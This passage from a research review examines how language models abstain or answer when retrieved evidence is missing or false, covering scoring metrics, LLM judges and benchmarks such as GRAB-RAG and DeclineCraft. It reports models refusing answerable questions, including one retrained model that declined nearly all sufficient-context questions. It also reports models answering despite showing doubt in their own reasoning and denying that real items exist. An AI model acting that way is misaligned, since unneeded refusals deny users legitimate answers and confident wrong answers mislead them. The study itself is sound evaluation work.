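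The false abstention rate depends heavily on which questions go into the denominator. Setiawan includes only those that the model answers correctly with full supporting evidence under the prompt that tells it when to abstain. This avoids penalising a model for declining a question it would have got wrong, but it also makes the rate zero by construction for this prompt with full evidence. Yet models answered 79.3 per cent of the questions under this prompt, down from 91.7 per cent under one that did not mention abstention, and 45.8 per cent of the 378 lost answers had been correct.

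Accuracy among answered questions has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions without passages and removed the correct option from half of them, so that the right choice for those was "I Don't Know/None of the above". On questions about South Indian classical music, GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct option for 48.0 per cent of the answerable questions. Yet only 30.1 per cent of all the answers it gave were right, because it also answered about two thirds of the unanswerable questions. With fewer unanswerable questions, the 30.1 per cent would have been higher even if the model had behaved in the same way.

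Thakur and colleagues avoid this by computing each rate within its own class of questions, and then combine the two rates as if the classes were equal in size. If *a* is the share of answerable questions that a model attempts and *c* is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, their combined score, called balanced F1, simplifies to:

balanced F1 = 2*a* ÷ (*a* + 2 − *c*)

A perfect model scores 1, one that never abstains scores 0.67, and one that always abstains scores 0. The score does not depend on whether the attempted answers are correct, which Thakur and colleagues report separately.

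### Scoring confidence

If a model gives a confidence level with each response, an evaluator can set a threshold afterwards and count only the answers that meet it. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions whose answers count, and should also lower risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

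The area under this curve summarises it in one number. To calculate it, the evaluator ranks all *n* responses from most to least confident and finds *r*ₖ, the share of errors among the top *k*, for every *k* from 1 to *n*. The area is the average of these shares:

AURC = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Suppose two models each give four answers, one of which is wrong. The first model has the lowest confidence in its wrong answer, so the shares are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. The second has the highest confidence in its wrong answer, so the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52. Both models are 75 per cent accurate, but only the first model's confidence helps to decide which answer to withhold.

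Setiawan counts a justified abstention as correct, but two of the methods in GRAB-RAG give some abstentions a confidence of zero. This puts them at the bottom of the ranking, where correct responses make the area larger, and so worse. According to Setiawan, this is why the two methods have slightly larger areas (0.451 and 0.452) than the plain instruction to abstain (0.434), even though they answer far fewer misleading questions.

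Expected calibration error measures whether the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. The evaluator sorts responses into bins by confidence, often ten of them. For bin *m*, let *n*ₘ be the number of responses, *a*ₘ the share that are correct and *c*ₘ their average confidence. Setiawan uses the midpoint of the bin for *c*ₘ instead of the average. The error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

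ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

A model that always states 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 0.20. However, a low calibration error does not guarantee a good risk-coverage curve. A model that always states 75 per cent confidence and is right 75 per cent of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence cannot help in choosing which answers to withhold because it never changes.

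### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on 100 questions with supporting evidence, 100 with missing evidence and 100 with misleading evidence. As in GRAB-RAG, the right decision is to answer correctly when the evidence supports an answer and to abstain otherwise.

| Evidence | Right decisions by system A | Right decisions by system B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 95 | 40 |
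| Missing | 90 | 98 |
| Misleading | 30 | 85 |
| **Overall score, equal shares (%)** | **71.7** | **74.3** |
| **Overall score, shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent (%)** | **91.5** | **45.2** |

System B scores higher than A if the three conditions are equally common, but A scores much higher if 90 per cent of contexts are sound. If missing and misleading contexts are equally common, B leads only when they together make up more than about 64 per cent of all contexts. Few people would keep using a search tool that failed that often, so the equal split favours B under conditions that a deployed system should rarely face.

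A realistic mix doesn't show which model is better either, because some errors do more harm than others. Over 1,000 questions with the 90-5-5 mix, B makes about 32 fewer errors than A on faulty evidence and 495 more on supporting evidence. If the extra errors are all unnecessary refusals, B is the better choice only where a bad answer does at least about sixteen times as much harm as a refusal. That might be true of advice on drug doses, but probably not of film trivia. An overall score doesn't show this trade-off, so a benchmark has to report results for each condition separately.

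Real models can be even more lopsided than system B. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that one of several retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 96.7 per cent of the multi-hop questions with insufficient contexts, compared with 43.4 per cent for the original model. But it also abstained on 95.6 per cent of the multi-hop questions with sufficient contexts, and answered none of them correctly. The first figure alone would have made the training look successful.

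### Labelling free text

Before calculating any of these rates, someone has to decide whether each response is an answer or an abstention. Setiawan's software forces every reply to contain a field that reads either "answer" or "abstain", so nobody has to interpret it. Lai and Huang tell the model to abstain with a fixed code and no explanation. Both methods make scoring easier but prevent the model from putting a warning in its answer. A model that noticed the false year could not answer "The passage gives 1972, but I recall 1969" without breaking Lai and Huang's instructions.

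String matching is the cheapest way to label ordinary prose. A program converts the response to lower case, removes the punctuation and looks for certain words. In *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research use a strict version that accepts only "unknown" as an abstention and a looser version that accepts several phrases. The strict version would miss "The passages do not give his birth year". The looser list in the accompanying example code includes "not", which the program looks for anywhere in the response, even inside other words. It would therefore count both "He was born in 1970, not 1972" and "Nottingham" as abstentions. The prompt asks for only the exact answer, which should make such errors less common, but a model that gives wordier answers could still gain or lose points because of its phrasing.

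The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the response with definitions of the possible labels and returns one of them. Lai and Huang have four labels: correct, planted answer, abstention and other error. Their main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also wrote the passages, so they had GPT-5.1 relabel 200 responses, 50 with each label. The two judges agreed on 92.0 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

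κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With four equally common labels, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so κ is 0.893. Agreement was 100 per cent on responses the main judge had labelled correct, 98 per cent on abstentions, 90 per cent on planted answers and 80 per cent on other errors. GPT-5.1 labelled seven of those 50 other errors correct, which suggests that the judges differed over how close an answer must be to the reference to count as correct.

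In a larger check of 6,314 responses, the judges agreed on 99.4 per cent. The main judge had labelled 95 per cent of the responses as planted answers, so the overall agreement rate mostly reflects that one label. Among the other 317 responses, the judges agreed on 309. No people took part in either check, so an error that both models make would not show up.

Thakur and colleagues compared their judge's labels with people's. The judge labels each response as an abstention, an answer or a premise denial, in which the model asserts without grounds that something named in the question does not exist. For example, a model that has never read about copper horse armour may declare that *Minecraft* has no such item. Three students labelled 70 responses, and the judge agreed with the majority on 96 per cent of them. The students agreed with each other much less, with an average κ of 0.57 between pairs.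 The 96 per cent figure therefore depends on taking a majority vote, which hides real disagreement about what some responses mean.

Most of the disagreements involved nine responses that began with the refusal the prompt requested and then denied that the item existed. At least two of the three students labelled seven of these as premise denials. When two other language models relabelled 1,008 responses, their labels matched the main judge's on 92.8 and 86.8 per cent. Most of the differences again involved responses of this kind, which the other models often labelled as abstentions.

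An abstention followed by a guess causes a similar problem, as in "The passages do not give Bong's birth year, but he was probably born around 1970." The looser string search would count this as an abstention because it contains "not". Thakur and colleagues instruct the judge to count it as an answer, and they include an example in which a response states that the context doesn't mention a food item and then estimates its effect from similar foods. This rule is reasonable when a program will use only the final value, though a human reader might prefer the hedged guess to a bare refusal.

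Judging whether an answer is correct is harder than identifying its type. Thakur and colleagues use three models from different families as judges, which score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 against a reference answer. Students also scored 30 answers. Agreement, measured by a weighted κ that penalises larger differences more, averaged 0.66 between the judges' mean score and each student's score, and 0.42 between pairs of students. The three judges ranked the systems in almost the same order, but their average scores differed by up to 12.1 percentage points. Comparisons between systems scored by the same judges are therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure.

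The choice of categories can affect the scores more than the judge's mistakes do. DeclineCraft does not count premise denials as abstentions. Under this rule, Cohere's Command A abstained correctly on 69.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions when it had retrieved passages, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models did so on 35.1 per cent. If Thakur and colleagues had counted premise denials as abstentions, the figures would have been 72.0 per cent for Command A and 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5.

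## Do models notice when the evidence is missing?

Models often fail to notice that evidence is missing, although the measured failure rate ranges from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent, depending on the model, its instructions and how the evidence was removed. The problem predates chatbots. When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, a reading system that had scored 86 out of 100 on the original SQuAD scored only 66 on the new version. (The score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.) That system had been trained on examples of questions that the paragraph did not answer. A general-purpose language model usually has no such training for the task at hand, and it can also answer from the large amount of information it has memorised.

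### Answering more with passages than without

Joren and colleagues compared models with and without retrieved passages. They used questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue (where each question requires combining two to four facts) and FreshQA (where answers change over time). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test cases, labelled each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient.

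The models abstained less when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent, GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer a question once a passage supplies the answer. Gemini's rate without passages is also not very informative, because it declined every question.

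When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o in these cases but also gave fewer correct answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that being given any passages at all may make a model more confident, though they did not test this.

### Right answers without enough evidence

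The same models were correct on 35 to 62 per cent of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of these correct answers, because the models answered many of the questions correctly without any context. But some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded the questions that a model could answer from memory alone.

Some of the remaining answers may be luck. A model that guesses has an even chance on a yes-or-no question or one with two candidates, such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. If a question is ambiguous, a model can also happen to choose the interpretation the test designers intended.

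In other cases, the passages supply part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One question is which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A model that has learned the sitcom's cast can answer, even though it might not have been able to name the film's actresses without the context. Another question requires the model to infer that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which the context doesn't state. A few questions require so much cross-referencing that the rater may have called the evidence insufficient when a more patient reader could have worked out the answer. The rater and the grader also make clear mistakes.

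A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the model noticed the gap. The model may have guessed without noticing it, or noticed that the sitcom role was missing and reasonably supplied it from memory. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose both kinds of correct answer, so Joren and colleagues advise against relying on sufficiency alone to decide when to abstain.

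### Twelve models with an explicit instruction

Models may answer without evidence because they haven't been told they can decline. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by instructing twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts, drawn evenly from six datasets. The last column of the table shows each model's answer rate on sufficient contexts minus its answer rate on insufficient ones. A model that ignored the evidence would score 0, and a perfect model would score 100.

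| Model | Answers with sufficient evidence (%) | Answers with insufficient evidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.7 | 99.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.3 | 81.7 | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 97.0 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 83.7 | 68.0 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 92.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3 | 53.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7 | 64.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.0 | 55.3 | 28.7 |
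| Qwen3-8B | 88.7 | 61.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0 | 40.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.3 | 48.7 | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 81.7 | 40.0 | 41.7 |

All but the smallest model responded to the evidence to some extent, but even Phi-4 answered two in five of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of these than Qwen3-8B, but it also declined 29.7 per cent of the questions with good evidence. Within the Qwen3 family, the difference between how often a model declines without good evidence and how often it declines with it mostly grows with model size.

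The result was very different in Setiawan's GRAB-RAG, where three small models given a similar instruction answered about 1 per cent or less of the questions with missing evidence. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain this, because one of the three, Phi-4-mini, is a smaller relative of the Phi-4 in the table.

The most likely explanation is how much of the evidence remained, though neither experiment tested this. GRAB-RAG's hard negatives include no supporting passage and no other passage with a form of the answer. In their multi-hop cases, Chen and colleagues usually removed only part of the support, which can leave the answer in the context and lead a model to fill in the missing link. The larger collection they drew their cases from includes 1,796 MuSiQue pairs in which the answer's exact words appear in both the sufficient and the insufficient context.

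The questions also differ, as some of Chen and colleagues' cases come from SQuAD 2.0, which includes tempting wrong answers. The response format may also matter. GRAB-RAG has a field that requires a choice between "answer" and "abstain" every time, while the twelve models had to volunteer the word "unanswerable" in a reply of at most 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Separate answer rates for each construction and format would show which of these inferences is right.

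### Questions that memory cannot answer

These experiments used questions whose answers a model might remember. DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, tries to prevent models from answering from memory. Models can search only the 2,642 pages that the game's wiki had on 31 March 2025. Those pages supplied the facts for 700 answerable questions, while 170 pages created between April 2025 and September 2026 supplied the facts for 300 unanswerable ones.

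A language model wrote both kinds of question in the same way. It wrote a short situation based on the old pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, and added a question about a fact from an old or a new page. The situation makes the test harder because it steers the search towards the pages it was based on. For 71.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the retriever returned at least one of the passages the model had used to write the situation. When Thakur and colleagues removed the situations, the average abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9 to 57.4 per cent.

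Some of the tested models came out after March 2025, and their developers have not said when their training data ends, so they might have been trained on the new pages. To check, Thakur and colleagues asked all the models the unanswerable questions without any passages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy, at 19.8 per cent. Its training data ends in June 2024, so it must have been guessing from older rules of the game. No model with an unknown training cutoff did better, so it is unlikely that these models had learned much from the new pages, though they may have learned a few facts.

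One unanswerable question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old wiki describes only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer, and added that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without passages, invented a value of 8. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, with thinking (written-out reasoning) on, said copper horse armour is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It then offered the value for golden horse armour instead.

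The Qwen3 reply is a premise denial. It treats an item's absence from the available sources as proof that the item doesn't exist, even though it sounds careful. A player holding the armour would know the reply was wrong, but a program acting on it might record a value of 0. In fairness, the prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge. Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether such a warning would reduce premise denials.

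### One search helps, but further searches undo some of the gain

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off, which gives 40 configurations. The table shows the average results with no retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two further rounds of searching.

| | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
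| Abstentions (%) | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Premise denials (%) | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Attempted answers (%) | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted answers (%) | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Accuracy (%) | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single search significantly raised the abstention rate in 38 of the 40 configurations. Joren and colleagues' results seem to contradict this because they measured abstention across all questions, including many that the passages made answerable. In DeclineCraft, models with one search declined more of the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones. The passages may also make missing information easier to notice. When asked about copper horse armour, Gemma noted that the text listed four other materials, a comparison it could hardly have made so directly from memory.

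In the repeated condition, a model first reads the five passages and judges whether they are sufficient. If it judges them insufficient, it writes up to five follow-up questions, which bring in up to five more passages. It can do this twice before it answers. The abstention rate fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

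GPT-OSS 120B did not consistently recognise that it lacked evidence about the Sulfur Cube, a creature with twelve types that was added after the cut-off. Asked for the types, the model invented three when it had no passages. With one search, it correctly abstained. With further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, said this was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

Part of the decline in abstention may come from reading more text. For the 11 models that Thakur and colleagues also tested with ten passages from a single search, the average abstention rate was 56.8 per cent with five passages, 51.7 per cent with ten and 44.9 per cent with repeated searches. But repeated searching also changes the queries and adds a self-assessment step, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

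The final prompt contains the question and the accumulated passages but not the model's earlier verdict that they were insufficient. After the last round of searching, the model answers without judging the passages again. Including the earlier verdict in the final prompt might make the model abstain more often, though Thakur and colleagues did not try this.

Better search methods had a similar but smaller effect. On average, 12 models abstained 59.4 per cent of the time with plain keyword search and 54.7 per cent with the usual mixture of keyword search and search by meaning. Adding query rewriting and re-ranking lowered the average to 49.8 per cent. The rate fell for all 12 models, but few of the individual differences between search methods were statistically significant. One possible reason for the fall is that a better retriever finds passages that more nearly answer the question, which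 are easier to mistake for an answer.

### Larger and newer models

The table gives results for some of the 27 models with one search. For models that let thinking be switched on or off, the figures are for runs with it off.

| Model | Released | Abstains on unanswerable (%) | Attempts answerable (%) | Accuracy on answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 87.7 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
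| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 83.3 | 95.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 73.7 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low thinking) | December 2025 | 71.3 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (always thinks) | August 2025 | 70.3 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 56.7 | 92.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 2026 | 36.0 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | September 2025 | 13.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

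Qwen3.5 27B has the highest accuracy in the table but abstains less often than Gemma 3 4B, a model about a seventh of its size. Across the 20 open models, Thakur and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between size and abstention was −0.24, which could be due to chance. Across all 27 models, release date was not significantly associated with abstention either.

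A sample of 20 or 27 models is too small to rule out a modest effect, and differences between families may hide an effect within a family. Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were better at distinguishing sufficient from insufficient evidence, though part of that trend came from models too small to appear in DeclineCraft. It is safer to conclude that a buyer can't use a model's size or accuracy to predict how often it will abstain when it lacks an answer.

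### Thinking and premise denial

Without retrieval, turning thinking on significantly lowered the abstention rate for 8 of the 13 models that let users turn it on or off, and significantly raised it for none. The average fall was 14 percentage points. The rate fell from 45.0 to 6.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 49.0 to 11.4 per cent for Qwen3 30B-A3B.

Thakur and colleagues compared the replies question by question to see what replaced the abstentions that were lost when thinking was on. A little over half became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. In total, 372 abstentions became premise denials with thinking on, while 51 premise denials became abstentions. A model with more room to reason seems to search its memory for the item, fail to find it and conclude that it does not exist.

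With one search, thinking had almost no average effect on how often models abstained. It raised the abstention rate by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 35.0 to 63.4 per cent, while Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 36.0 to 15.6 per cent. Advice to turn thinking on or off therefore has to depend on the model and on whether it has passages to read.

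Some of these findings depend on the rule that a premise denial is not an abstention. Thakur and colleagues repeated the analysis under a lenient rule that counts both as correct:

| Finding | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| One search compared with none | higher in 38 of 40 configurations | higher in 32 of 40 |
| Repeated searches compared with one | lower in 30 of 40 | lower in 22 of 40 |
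| Thinking, without retrieval | lower in 8 of 13 models, higher in none | lower in 3 of 13, higher in 5 |
| Newer models, with one search | no significant association | higher rates (correlation 0.47) |

The retrieval findings hold under the lenient rule, but the findings on thinking and release date do not. Newer models look better under this rule because they more often decline in some form, and many of them do so by denying that the item exists. Someone who only wants to avoid invented values could reasonably prefer the lenient rule, but a denial can also include an invented value, such as the 0 given for copper horse armour. The strict rule is the better measure of whether a model recognises the limits of its information.

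### Missing context and other unanswerable questions

A model may also have to decline for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many of these questions concern unsolved problems, false premises, matters of opinion, unclear requests or facts that have changed since training. Twelve of the datasets lack context needed for an answer, but only a few of those resemble retrieval, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER, which has questions about computer science papers. In others, part of the problem itself is missing. For three maths and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question, leaving, for example, a request for a total without the numbers to add up.

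Results differed greatly between these groups. Models declined to answer nearly all the questions in a set about unknowable facts, but almost none of the medical questions in MediQ that gave no details about the patient. An overall average is therefore a poor measure of how models handle missing evidence. The highest average abstention rate was 71 per cent, for Qwen2.5 32B, followed by GPT-4o at 69 per cent. Size again made little difference, with Llama 3.1 8B at 66 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B at 68 per cent.

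Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3 8B, at successive stages of training after it had learned to predict text. Training on example conversations improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it when context was missing. They suspect that the examples included few questions with missing context. If so, a model can learn to decline an unanswerable question about the future without learning to check whether a document contains the information needed for an answer.

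Their best-known finding is that models trained to reason abstained less often than the models they were built from. The average abstention rate fell from 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 46 per cent for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B to 43 per cent for its reasoning version, s1.1. Abstention also fell on the four maths and science sets with missing information, where s1.1 sometimes invented the missing numbers, although it was more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B on the answerable versions. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and on one set made it worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

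This result differs from DeclineCraft's finding about thinking because Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after extra training, while Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off in a single model. The scoring differs too. AbstentionBench counts caveats, requests for clarification and corrections of a false premise as abstentions, so a shift towards premise denial would not necessarily lower its scores. The fall in abstention therefore seems to reflect more definite answers. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the information on whether each question called for abstention before it labelled the reply, which may have influenced borderline cases. It agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a test sample.

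These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning even when they expressed none in their final answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely with maths problems made unanswerable, often by removing information. They told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The abstention rate ranged from 16.9 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

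Liu and colleagues then took problems where a model had failed to abstain, interrupted its reasoning at several points, and asked for an immediate answer. In over half of the cases where the model had originally reasoned until it ran out of space, it replied "I don't know" at least once, though the repeated interruptions gave it several chances to do so. The models could often explain the flaw as well, but this is weaker evidence that they had noticed it themselves, because the request for an explanation told them that the problem was unanswerable. Even so, models probably sometimes fail to abstain despite having detected that a problem may be unanswerable.

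### Results from the second half of 2026

The newest models in DeclineCraft are the two versions of Gemma 4, from April 2026, and its closed models are smaller, cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger and later models may do better. Chen and colleagues tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from September 2026, but they used it to judge contexts rather than to answer questions. They gave it Joren and colleagues' instructions for labelling contexts and showed it sufficient and insufficient versions of cases from the same six datasets.

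GPT-6 Luna gave both members the same label in 26 to 57 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Only one member of each pair is sufficient, so each of these ties contains a mistake unless the dataset's own label is wrong. When Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half right, the model scored 78.4 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its lowest score was 67.6 per cent on NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events that no model could have memorised.

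## Do models notice when the evidence is wrong?

Models often repeat a false answer from a passage, even when they answer the same question correctly without it. In 2021, researchers worried more that models seemed to ignore the passage and repeat what they had learned in training. Since then, both the models and the methods of writing false passages have changed.

### From ignoring passages to believing them

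Longpre and colleagues measured the older fault with the memorisation ratio. They took questions that a model answered correctly from the original passage, substituted a different answer in the passage and asked again. If *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, then:

memorisation ratio = *p*ₒ ÷ (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

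A model that always follows the passage scores 0, and one that always keeps its original answer scores 1. The ratio leaves out responses that match neither answer. In one experiment with T5, an early Google language model, these made up 36 per cent of responses. Another 17 per cent were the original answer and 47 per cent were the substitute, which gives a ratio of 0.27. Longpre and colleagues read 40 responses that matched neither answer and found that the model had made up almost half of them. For example, when an edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken) as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

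On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. This suggested that larger models would rely even less on their passages. But adding edited passages to the training data lowered the ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent on the training questions. Longpre and colleagues considered this an improvement because they wanted models to follow the passages they were given, but a model with a ratio near zero would also follow a false passage.

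Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, traced the high ratios to readers trained on one passage at a time. In Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the answer to about half of the questions, while a set of 100 passages contained it for 89 per cent. A reader trained on 100 passages therefore learns that it can usually copy the answer from them. When they replaced the answer in every passage with a different one, such a reader had a ratio of 3.6 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for one trained on single passages. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 8.5 and 34.8 per cent.

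Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed. When a false answer replaced the true one in a random half of the passages that had contained it, the reader gave the true answer to 52 per cent of the Natural Questions items and the false answer to 25 per cent. The reader also seemed to rely on only a few passages. It still gave the true answer 69 per cent of the time when that answer remained only in the three passages that influenced it most.

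The same reader often failed to detect that a passage no longer supported an answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, Chen, Zhang and Choi changed "won" in "the 1995 Bills won" to "did not win", "might win" or "will win". They made similar changes for other questions. Even when they had altered every sentence that contained the answer, the reader repeated the original answer 71 to 87 per cent of the time. It seems to have copied phrases of the right type regardless of what the sentence meant.

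Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models from 2023 with coherent passages written by a language model. The table gives the memorisation ratio for different mixtures of passages that agreed with a model's first answer and passages that contradicted it. The questions are about entities ranging from famous to obscure.

| Passages that agree / contradict | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 2 70B (%) |
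|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 / 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 / 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

When every passage contradicted GPT-4's answer, the model almost always abandoned it. With a single supporting passage, it kept its answer about half the time, even when two other passages contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages also affected some models. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 per cent when it came last, while GPT-4's rate barely changed. These figures measure how often a model kept its first answer, not how often it was correct, since GPT-4 got 48.7 per cent of the questions wrong without any passages.

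GPT-4 held on most firmly to its answers about the most popular entities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of small research models. They defined the susceptibility of a question as the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's answer, *A*, that comes from knowing which context, *C*, it received:

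susceptibility = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a score of zero means the context makes no difference. In the model they examined most closely, entities that appeared more often in the training data tended to have lower scores. The model should therefore be more likely to accept a false birth year for an obscure director than for Bong Joon-ho.

### Missing and misleading passages compared

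Setiawan's GRAB-RAG tests how small models treat the same question with missing and with misleading evidence. It takes 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and presents them with five passages, in four versions:

- Supporting contexts contain only passages that support the answer, with repeats where the dataset has fewer than five.
- Degraded contexts have three supporting passages, again with repeats, and two hard negatives.
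- Missing contexts have five hard negatives.
- Misleading contexts have one supporting passage, edited to give a false answer, and four hard negatives.

The three models are Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and Setiawan ran compressed versions on a single consumer graphics card. Each model followed five policies, and the table gives the average share of questions answered under each policy.

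| Policy | Supporting (%) | Degraded (%) | Missing (%) | Misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 91.7 | 91.4 | 6 | 58.2 |
| Also abstain if they are not enough | 79.3 | 79.0 | under 1 | 41.6 |
| Reason first about whether they are enough | 78.5 | 76.0 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Compare the answer with one from memory | 33.4 | 32.9 | under 1 | 13.3 |
| Check the passages against an answer from memory | 54.7 | 41.3 | under 1 | 14.0 |

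When given the explicit instruction to abstain, models declined almost every question with missing evidence but answered 41.6 per cent of those with misleading evidence. Of these answers, 63 per cent repeated the planted name, date or number, and only 3 per cent were correct. The share of questions with misleading evidence that models answered ranged from 13.6 per cent for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3 per cent for Llama on Natural Questions.

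Reasoning about sufficiency hardly helped because a misleading context, like the one with Bong's false birth year, can be sufficient to answer the question even though the answer it gives is wrong. Most of the small improvement came from Phi-4-mini, whose answer rate on misleading Natural Questions items fell from 43.1 to 25.7 per cent. But it also declined to answer 16.2 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly from supporting passages. Llama's answer rate on the misleading items stayed at 74.3 per cent.

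The last two policies add a check made outside the model. The model answers the question a second time without passages, and the check applies only if the model reports a confidence of at least 50 out of 100. In the first policy, a program compares the two answers and abstains if they share too few words. In the second, a separate language model judges whether any passage contradicts the answer given without passages, and the system abstains if one does.

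Both checks stopped many false answers, but the first also stopped 49.8 per cent of the correct answers that the models had given from supporting passages, and the second stopped 31.0 per cent. The checks were unreliable because the models' memory gave the right answer to only 12.0 per cent of the questions used for the misleading condition. If a model misremembers Bong's birth year as 1970, a passage with the true year fails the check just as a passage with a false year would. Phi-4-mini declined 95 per cent of the HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so it usually had no remembered answer to compare with the passage.

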